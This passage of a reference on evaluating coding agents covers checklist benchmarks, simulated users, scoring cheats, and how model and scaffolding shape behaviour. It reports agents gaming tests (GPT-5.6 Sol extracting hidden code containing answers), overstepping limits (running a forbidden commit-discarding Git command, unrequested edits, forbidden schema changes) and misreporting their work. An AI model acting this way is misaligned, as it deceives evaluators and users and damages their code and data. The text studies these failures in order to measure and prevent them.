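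Ding and colleagues take the gap as a sign that agents are fragile over long tasks, but the arithmetic would produce a gap even if agents never got worse as they worked. Their better evidence is that for most models, though not Opus 4.5, the task rate was lower on longer runs. But this may be because longer runs involve harder tasks.

Splitting one check into three can also lower the task rate without any change in the agent, so two task rates are comparable only if they come from the same checklist. The task rate also counts an unwanted emoji the same as a destroyed file. In OctoBench, 79.2% of the checks concern formats, styles and policies, and only 12.5% test whether the agent implemented the required code, so an agent with a high check rate may still have failed at the main task.

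The ranking of the models hardly changed from one judge to another, although Opus 4.5's task rate ranged from 25.86% to 31.26%. Agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right, because they may make the same mistakes. The human audit reviewed the checks but not the judges' verdicts on the runs.

A checklist of this kind probably covers broken rules better than overreach. If no instruction mentions the customer page and none of the 16 reference runs touches it, GPT-5.1 might not write a check that the agent left the page alone.

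A companion set of 32 tasks shows why checks should cover what the agent finally did. Each task contains one deliberate contradiction between two sources of instructions. Models followed the user over the project file in 66.7% to 95.7% of cases, but split much more evenly between the user and the system prompt. In one scenario, the user asked for a Git command that discards commits, which the system prompt prohibited. Six of the eight models always refused, while ChatGLM-4.6 always ran the command. In one run, it first checked the repository and suggested backups, so a check for precautions alone would have passed that run.

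### Replacing the user with a model

Clarification benchmarks such as *Ambig-SWE* have a model play the user. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) does the same with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agent starts with a short request that omits key details. Llama 3.3 70B plays the user and answers the agent's messages in an assigned persona. It has the full issue text, but not the solution or the tests.

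Before the simulated user sends a reply, the same model checks it for invented facts and for claims the user couldn't make, such as having run new code. Human reviewers found 97.5% of conversations free of such faults with this step and 82.5% without it.

The simulated user's replies helped considerably. On a sample of 50 issues, GPT-5-mini solved 68% with the simulated user and 40% when every message after the first got the reply that the user wasn't available. GPT-5 fell from 58% to 44%. On the full set, four models averaged 32.9% success with the ordinary OpenHands agent and 46.9% with one that kept a list of the details it still needed, such as the expected behaviour, and asked for them.

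In one failed conversation, GPT-5 sent a long list of questions about a small fix, and the simulated user answered only two. The agent didn't ask again how to treat invalid input, which was the question that mattered, and guessed wrong. A shorter list might have prevented the failure, but a builder couldn't learn that from the final score alone. The faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified's tests also affect the scores, so some agents may have understood the user correctly and still failed.

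Deciding how much the simulated user should know is difficult. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) models its user's behaviour on real coding sessions and gives that user both the task and the reference solution. This user can judge whether the agent is heading towards a correct solution, as a real developer often can, but might reveal part of the answer. King and Flanigan's user can't leak a solution, but may be unable to answer questions that the issue text doesn't cover.

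### How simulated users differ from people

The best comparisons of simulated users with real people come from customer service rather than coding. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks an agent to change an order or a flight. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave their information too early. When an agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people pushed back. This made the tasks easier, and agents succeeded more often than they did with people.

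An index from 0 to 100 combined behaviour, task results and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. Simulated users also rated the agents too generously; GPT-5.1's overall ratings, for instance, were too high by 18% of the scale.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that the choice of user simulator also affects the measured success rate. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If success rose nine points after a prompt change, many builders would take that as proof that the new prompt works.

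They then chose 18 tasks spread evenly across six levels of difficulty, so that success with a simulated user averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but the differences were larger at some levels. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated user, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Chance probably explains part of these differences, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task five times may succeed on the sixth. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and results with the simulated user were a less accurate predictor for the second group.

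The participants in both studies acted out a customer's instructions, so even they weren't pursuing intentions of their own. A developer whose shop depends on the orders page might be less patient than a model or a paid participant.

Simulated users are still useful for testing many versions of the scaffolding cheaply. The builder should use the same simulator for every version, repeat important comparisons with a second simulator, and have a few real users try the version that scores best. The simulator's instructions should include some awkward behaviour, such as answering only one question out of three or changing a requirement halfway through. The simulator's rating of the agent shouldn't count towards the score.

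### Deciding how to count a cheat

Even with a complete record of every run, the result can depend on a scoring rule. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

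| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

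How to score a cheat depends on what the evaluation is for. Counting it as a failure may be too strict when estimating what a model can do, because the model might have been able to complete the task honestly. When measuring whether the user got what they intended, a cheat should count as a failure. If the agent makes the orders page look fast by having it recognise the speed test, the developer still has a slow page, even if the agent could have made it faster.

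Suppose that, of 10 runs, 6 succeed honestly, 2 cheat and 2 fail. The success rate is 60% if cheats count as failures, 75% (6 of 8) if they are excluded, and 80% if they count as successes. The builder should choose how to count cheats before the first run and publish the number of cheats beside the rate. METR believes that the scaffolding's prompts and the wording of the task can also affect how often a model cheats, so the builder's own edits to either may change that number.

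### An evaluation of one's own

A team can use a few realistic tasks to measure whether its agent gives users what they intended. The procedure below is original to this reference but draws on the studies above.

For each task, the person who wants the work done should write down their intent before anyone runs the agent, because people who have seen a plausible result easily persuade themselves that it is what they wanted. They should list what the result must achieve, which rules apply, what the agent may change, and which details the request leaves open. For each open detail, they should note where the agent could find the answer. If neither the code nor the simulated user can provide it, they should note that any sensible choice is acceptable as long as the agent discloses it.

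The next step is to test the sheet itself. A correct solution written by a person should meet every line, and a deliberately bad one should fail the lines it was written to violate. For the orders page, the bad solution could show 25 orders but still fetch all of them. When Haing and colleagues checked their 49 problems, they found faults in 11, including visible tests that nobody could pass without knowing a hidden requirement.

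An evaluation should separately score the outcome, whether the agent followed the user's constraints, the scope of the agent's actions, and whether the agent's report was true and complete. The score for constraints should cover the whole run, not only the final code.

Ordinary code should do as much of the scoring as possible. It can compare the schema before and after, list the changed files and find the time of the first edit. A model can judge the rest, such as whether a report is misleading, but only after the team has compared its verdicts with human verdicts.

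The percentage of agreement is a poor measure for this. If 90 of 100 runs obey a rule, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time and catches no violations. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For the judge that passes everything, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.9, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The team should also count missed violations and false alarms separately, on a sample that contains plenty of violations.

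A model judge may be good enough for comparing two versions even if its verdicts on single runs are unreliable. King and Flanigan had a model rate how coherently agents steered a conversation. Its weighted kappa with human raters, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.51. Yet where people saw a clear difference between two systems, the judge ranked them in the same order as people did in 84.3% of cases. Such a judge shouldn't decide whether a single agent broke a rule.

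Finally, evaluators should run each task several times. An agent that obeys a rule in all of 20 runs could still violate it up to about 14% of the time, so 20 clean runs are weak reassurance for a rule that protects data.

### A score sheet for the orders page

In this invented run, the shop has already updated the old test that expected 60 orders on one page. Someone playing the developer approves a sensible plan and, when the agent reports that the page is still slow, replies, "Fine, add an index if you need one." The developer wrote the second column beforehand.

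| Measure | What she intended | Evidence from the run | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The page fetches no more orders than it shows | `measure_page` counted 25 | Yes |
| Outcome | The page loads in under a second with 40,000 orders | 0.4 seconds | Yes |
| Outcome | Search filters stay on from page to page (unsaid; the agent would have to ask) | The filter cleared on page two, and the agent hadn't asked | No |
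| Constraints | No edits before she accepts a plan | The first edit came after her approval | Yes |
| Constraints | No changes to tables or columns | The schemas differ by one index | Yes |
| Constraints | No index without her permission | The agent added it after her message | Yes |
| Constraints | The page uses the shared pagination component (from AGENTS.md) | The page imports and displays it | Yes |
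| Scope | Only the orders page and its query change | The agent also reformatted the customer page | No |
| Report | Every claim is true | "The orders page is now fast" is true only of the test database | No |
| Report | It mentions every change she didn't ask for | It omits the customer page | No |

All 42 of the shop's tests pass, so a benchmark based on them would record a complete success. But the sheet shows 2 of 3 lines met for outcome, 4 of 4 for constraints, 0 of 1 for scope and 0 of 2 for the report. A total of 6 out of 10 would be misleading, because it depends on how many lines she happened to write under each heading.

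The team can run the task many times and count how often the agent meets every line under a heading. For example, the team could run it 20 times before adding "Work quickly and finish the job" to the system prompt and 20 times after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Constraints | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Scope | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Report | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
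| All four | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The last row suggests that the new line made little difference, but the separate rows suggest that the agent may now finish more often and break more rules. With only 20 runs with the new line and 20 without, a fall from 19 to 15 could easily be chance, so the team should do more runs before deciding. If the fall is real, one extra finished page in every four runs may not be worth the broken rules.

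The developer should also look at some of the results without seeing their scores and decide whether she would accept them. If she rejects a page that met every line, the sheet is missing something she cares about. She can add it for the next round, but changing the old scores would undo the benefit of writing down her intent in advance.

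## Finding out whether the model or the scaffolding is at fault

Suppose the shop's score sheets show that the agent added a column to the orders table in 6 of 20 runs, even though the developer had forbidden schema changes. The team could switch to another model or repair the scaffolding, but the sheets don't show which would help. The answer depends partly on whether alignment with a user is a property of the model or of the whole system.

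### The case for the whole system

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that alignment is a property of the system. They imagine two medical assistants built on the same model. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The assistants behave differently, but no test of the model alone could distinguish them. They write this as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *B* is behaviour, *M* is the model, *S* is the scaffolding and *C* is the context of use, such as who the users are and who oversees the work.

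The scaffolding indisputably determines some of an agent's behaviour. If a permission check blocks a database migration, the new column never appears, whatever the model proposed. The disagreement is about whether the model or the scaffolding is responsible for what the model proposes.

The opposing view is that scaffolding only reveals dispositions the model already has. Rewriting a prompt doesn't change the model, so a model that alters the schema under one scaffold must already have tended to do so in those conditions. Stated this way, the view can't be wrong, because any behaviour would count as a disposition, and so it doesn't help a builder. A more useful version is the prediction that a model's behaviour in a plain test will carry over to the agents built on it.

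Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) call this assumption "scaffold-generalization" and argue against it in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. In a questionnaire-style test, the model reads a short description of a situation and usually picks from a few listed answers. An agent instead receives a stream of emails, files and tool results, has to work out which facts matter, and acts through tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that it is still an open empirical question whether the assumption holds.

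Three comparisons would help to answer it.

| Comparison | If behaviour depends mainly on the model | If it depends on the combination |
|---|---|---|
| The same models, with and without a scaffold | Scores stay close, or every model's score shifts by a similar amount | The shifts differ from model to model |
| Several models under two scaffolds | The models keep their ranking | The ranking changes |
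| A failed run, replayed with one part of the scaffolding changed | The failure usually recurs | The failure usually disappears |

### Six models under three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) made the first comparison with 60,112 scored answers. Six models answered test questions directly and through three scaffolds. One was a ReAct loop with a few simple tools. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the answer before the first copy revised it. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, sent them to separate fresh calls to the same model and combined the answers.

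The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and whether the model refused dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of safe answers without a scaffold, then the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy test) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
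| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

On average, the ReAct and critic scaffolds made almost no difference, so testing the models without them would have predicted the results well. Map-reduce did much more damage, but only to four of the models.

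Map-reduce also changed the format of the questions, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that those models became less safe. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. In a sample of calls that Gringras logged, about half of the original questions contained answer options, but only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers did. The final call included the full question, but it had to choose an option using the output of workers that mostly hadn't received the options.

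Gringras then restored the options and had five models answer 200 of the bias and truthfulness questions again. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 through map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186. Four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, while Llama 4 recovered none of its smaller loss. For most of the models, much of the loss on these questions came from a fault in the scaffolding that a builder could repair.

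In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 matched questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 higher for truthfulness and 19.6 higher for sycophancy. Part of these gaps may come from the scoring, since code marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. The experiment also tested a scaffold that gave every worker the whole question, which barely changed the results. Of 1,100 multiple-choice answers, 772 were safe or correct with the scaffold and 772 without it.

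The sycophancy questions provide the strongest evidence against the opposing view. On average across the models, map-reduce changed the share of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's share fell from 49.0% to 32.2% while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Nobody could have predicted these opposite shifts from the direct scores. The sub-questions may explain them. Half of Opus's sets of sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama's, and answers tended to be more sycophantic when the sub-questions repeated these details. This analysis was exploratory and doesn't establish a cause.

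In the study, the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, but even a small share can represent an important effect. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and most of the variation among answers has nothing to do with the scaffold. The differences between the four averages (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) would by themselves account for only about 0.4% of it, even though one scaffold makes roughly one more answer in 14 unsafe. The scaffold's share is also reduced because opposite shifts in different models tend to cancel out.

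The study used test questions, not coding tasks. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points when that model was excluded.

### One prompt, three models

A smaller experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues is more relevant here because it measured whether the agent helps its user. They gave three models four system prompts and no other scaffolding. In one, they told the model to help the user check its answer, and in another, to present a plan and wait for confirmation. Two raters, who didn't know which prompt was in use, scored the conversations from 0 to 2. The table gives averages for 12 underspecified requests per prompt.

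| Model | Helps the user check: plain prompt | Helps the user check: verification prompt | Lets the user steer: plain prompt | Lets the user steer: plan prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 0.42 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verification prompt raised Claude to the maximum score in all 12 conversations and had no detectable effect on GPT-4o. Llama scored lower with it than without it, but the differences in Llama's scores across the four prompts could be due to chance.

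Twelve conversations are enough to detect an effect as large as Claude's, but they could easily miss a moderate one. The result also doesn't show that GPT-4o can't follow a verification prompt, because an illustration in the paper, which wasn't part of the test, shows it responding to one with its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check them. The models are also about two years apart in age, and newer models from the same companies might respond more as Claude did.

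A builder has to retest a prompt after changing the model. If the shop relied on a sentence in the system prompt to make the agent show a plan, the sentence might work with Claude and have no effect with Llama. Withholding the editing tools until the developer accepts a plan would prevent early edits with either model.

The paper also reviewed 16 well-known benchmarks to see whether existing tests would reveal such differences. None scored whether a system helps its user check the result, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer. The sample included no benchmarks for coding agents, so the review doesn't show whether they have the same gap.

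### Whether scaffolds agree about the best model

If scaffolding only revealed a model's dispositions, two reasonable scaffolds should rank models in much the same order. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested this for task success using 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results. The runs cover nine benchmarks, 54 models (counting different reasoning settings separately) and 13 scaffolds.

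Their "inter-scaffold reliability" measures how well the models' scores under one scaffold agree with their scores under another on the same tasks:

reliability = (*M* + *T*/*n*) / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *P* + *E*/*n*)

- *M* is the variance due to lasting differences between the models.
- *T* is the variance that arises because different models do well on different tasks.
- *P* is the variance that arises because some models suit a particular scaffold better than others do.
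- *E* is the remaining variation, including chance.
- *n* is the number of tasks.

With many tasks, reliability approaches *M* / (*M* + *P*). If *M* is 3 and *P* is 1, reliability is 0.75. If the models are almost equally good, so that *M* is only 0.2, the same *P* gives 0.17. A low value can therefore mean either that scaffolds strongly affect the ranking or that the models differ little.

The reliability estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. If scores are normally distributed, two scaffolds would put a random pair of models in the same order about 55% of the time at a reliability of 0.151 and about 82% of the time at 0.852.

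Both estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Plausible values range from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The study doesn't measure whether agents respected users' constraints, and rankings based on that could be either more or less stable.

In the same data, rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold) were much more reliable than rankings of models alone, scoring 0.935 to 0.994 compared with 0.148 to 0.841 on a scale from 0 to 1. More tasks wouldn't close the gap, since even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. A team choosing an agent should therefore compare the complete systems it might use, while finding out which model is better in general requires testing more scaffolds.

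Hardy and colleagues also found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its total score. Two versions of the shop's agent might each follow the developer's rules in 15 of 20 tasks but fail on different ones, so the team should compare the results task by task.

### Tracing one failure

To find out why its agent added a column, which studies of many models can't show, the shop's team can take one failed run and work through four steps.

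1. *Replay the failure.* The team restores the code, the database and the conversation to the point just before the model proposed the column. It then calls the same model with the same text and settings 20 times, because identical text can produce different replies. Suppose the model proposes the column in 14 of the 20 replays.
2. *Read the exact text the model received.* Suppose it contains a summary that suggests storing the order date in its own column, and the ban on schema changes is missing. The scaffolding has lost a rule, but this may not have caused the failure, since the model might have ignored the rule anyway.
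3. *Change one part.* The team adds "Don't change the database schema" and replays the call 20 more times. If the column now appears once, the missing rule was the main cause. If it appears 12 times, restoring the rule isn't enough, and the team can next remove the summary's suggestion or try another model with the same text.
4. *Compare on the same tasks.* A replay covers only one moment in one session. The team should also run the old and repaired versions several times on a full set of tasks, including some that allow schema changes.

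The scaffolding has to save the full text of every call from the start, along with the tool results and the model's version and settings. Otherwise the team can only guess at what the model received.

A test can easily change more than one part by accident. Gringras restored the answer options but also told the workers to consider them, and that instruction may have produced some of the improvement. Another experiment in the same study used chains of four calls that differed only in how strictly they told the model to check for bias. The mildest wording never changed accuracy on the bias questions by more than 4 points. The strictest lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Someone who had compared only the strictest chain with a direct answer might have blamed the extra calls for a drop that the wording caused.

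### Comparing two models under two scaffolds

To find out whether a fix depends on the model, a team can test each of two models with each of two scaffolds. In this invented example, each combination attempts 100 tasks, and the table shows how often the agent followed all the user's constraints.

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Effect of using X instead of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | +20 points |
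| Model B | 70% | 68% | +2 points |
| A's lead over B | +10 points | −8 points | |

The interaction is the difference between the two scaffold effects, 20 − 2 = 18 points. It measures how much more the choice of scaffold matters for model A than for model B. An interaction of zero would mean X helped both models equally.

Averaging over the two scaffolds would hide all this, because model A averages 70% and model B 69%, which makes them look almost identical. The team also can't assign fixed shares of the blame to the model and the scaffold, because the gains from changing each can't simply be added together. If it uses model A with scaffold Y, switching scaffolds gains 20 points, switching models gains 8, and switching both gains only 10.

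The standard error of a percentage *p* from *n* independent tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *p* written as a fraction. For 80% and 100 tasks, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The other three standard errors are about 4.9, 4.6 and 4.7 points. To find the standard error of a difference, the team squares the standard errors involved, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. The 95% range extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

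| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold effect for model A | 20 points | 6.3 | 8 to 32 |
| Scaffold effect for model B | 2 points | 6.5 | −11 to 15 |
| Interaction | 18 points | 9.1 | 0.2 to 36 |

The team can be fairly confident that X helps model A, but it can't tell whether X helps model B. The evidence for an interaction is weak because its range only just excludes zero. The interaction is the hardest of the three to measure because it combines the uncertainty of all four cells. Halving the width of its range would take about 400 tasks per cell.

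Using the same 100 tasks in every cell can make the estimate more precise. Suppose model A keeps the constraints on 24 tasks only under X, on 4 only under Y, and on 56 under both. The effect is still 20 points, but the 95% range narrows from 8–32 to about 10–30, because tasks that are easy or hard under both scaffolds no longer add noise.

Even a clear result wouldn't show which part of scaffold X helps, since X and Y may differ in their prompts, tools and memory. To find out, the team would still have to change those parts one at a time.

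### More scaffolding, or a better-trained model

Once a team has found a fault, it can add a component to catch that fault in future, or keep the scaffolding small and rely on a better model. Guo and colleagues expect some of the scaffolding's work to move into training, so that models learn to plan, use tools, check results and recover from errors, but they don't expect the scaffolding to disappear. They think the question becomes how much behaviour to train into the model and how much to leave in the software around it.

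Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, argue for a minimal loop. In their framework, JAZ, the model acts by writing Python code, which can also start other copies of the model. Everything the model reads, including the user's prompt and the history, is also available to that code as a variable. The model can therefore pass the full history to another copy without retyping or summarising it.

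JAZ was tested with GPT-5.4 nano on a simulated university semester of 1,284 tasks. On the tasks that depended on information from more than 50 tasks earlier, it succeeded 69.9% of the time. Letta, a system with specialised memory tools, succeeded 61.8% of the time and cost more than twice as much. A version of the JAZ loop in which the prompt and history weren't variables succeeded only 32.0% of the time. On a second benchmark, where agents learned from earlier tasks, JAZ scored 74.2% and the other systems about 70%, a gap that could be due to chance.

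One exam question shows why the variables helped. The prompt warned that the exam was about fictional protocols taught in earlier lectures. In the version without variables, each agent had to write out the prompt again for the next one, and after dozens of handovers the warning was gone. The agent answered from real-world knowledge and was wrong. In one JAZ run, the history was still complete after 69 handovers, and the agent found the right lectures. A user's side constraint could disappear in the same way.

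This is good evidence that a small loop can beat a complicated one, but it also shows how much scaffolding matters. The two versions of the loop used the same model, and the 38-point gap between them came from a change in the scaffolding. JAZ also includes some scaffolding. In these tests it warned the model when its context was filling up, showed it a code template for handing over, and kept it working if it tried to stop early. The framework also lets a builder set cost limits and check results before accepting them. Li and colleagues suggest training models inside such a loop but haven't tried it, and their benchmarks measure task success, not whether agents respect users' wishes.

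Even a well-trained model depends on the scaffolding to deliver the developer's rules, but every added component can lose some of what she wrote, as happened to the answer options in map-reduce. A sensible compromise is to use little scaffolding to direct how the model works, while strictly limiting what it can do. The table below is this reference's own suggestion for where to start.

| What the tests show | Repair to try first |
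|---|---|
| The rule was missing from the context, and restoring it stops the failure | The part of the scaffolding that lost it |
| The rule was in the context, but several models break it | The surrounding text, such as a conflicting instruction or a misleading summary |
| The rule was in the context, and only one model breaks it | That model, or the prompt written for it |
| A single violation would do serious harm | A block in code, whatever the cause |

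A component that compensated for one model's weakness may be useless or harmful with the next. When the shop changes models, it can test the new one with and without each component and remove those that no longer help. It should keep any block that protects data, just as it should keep written rules about rare but serious mistakes.
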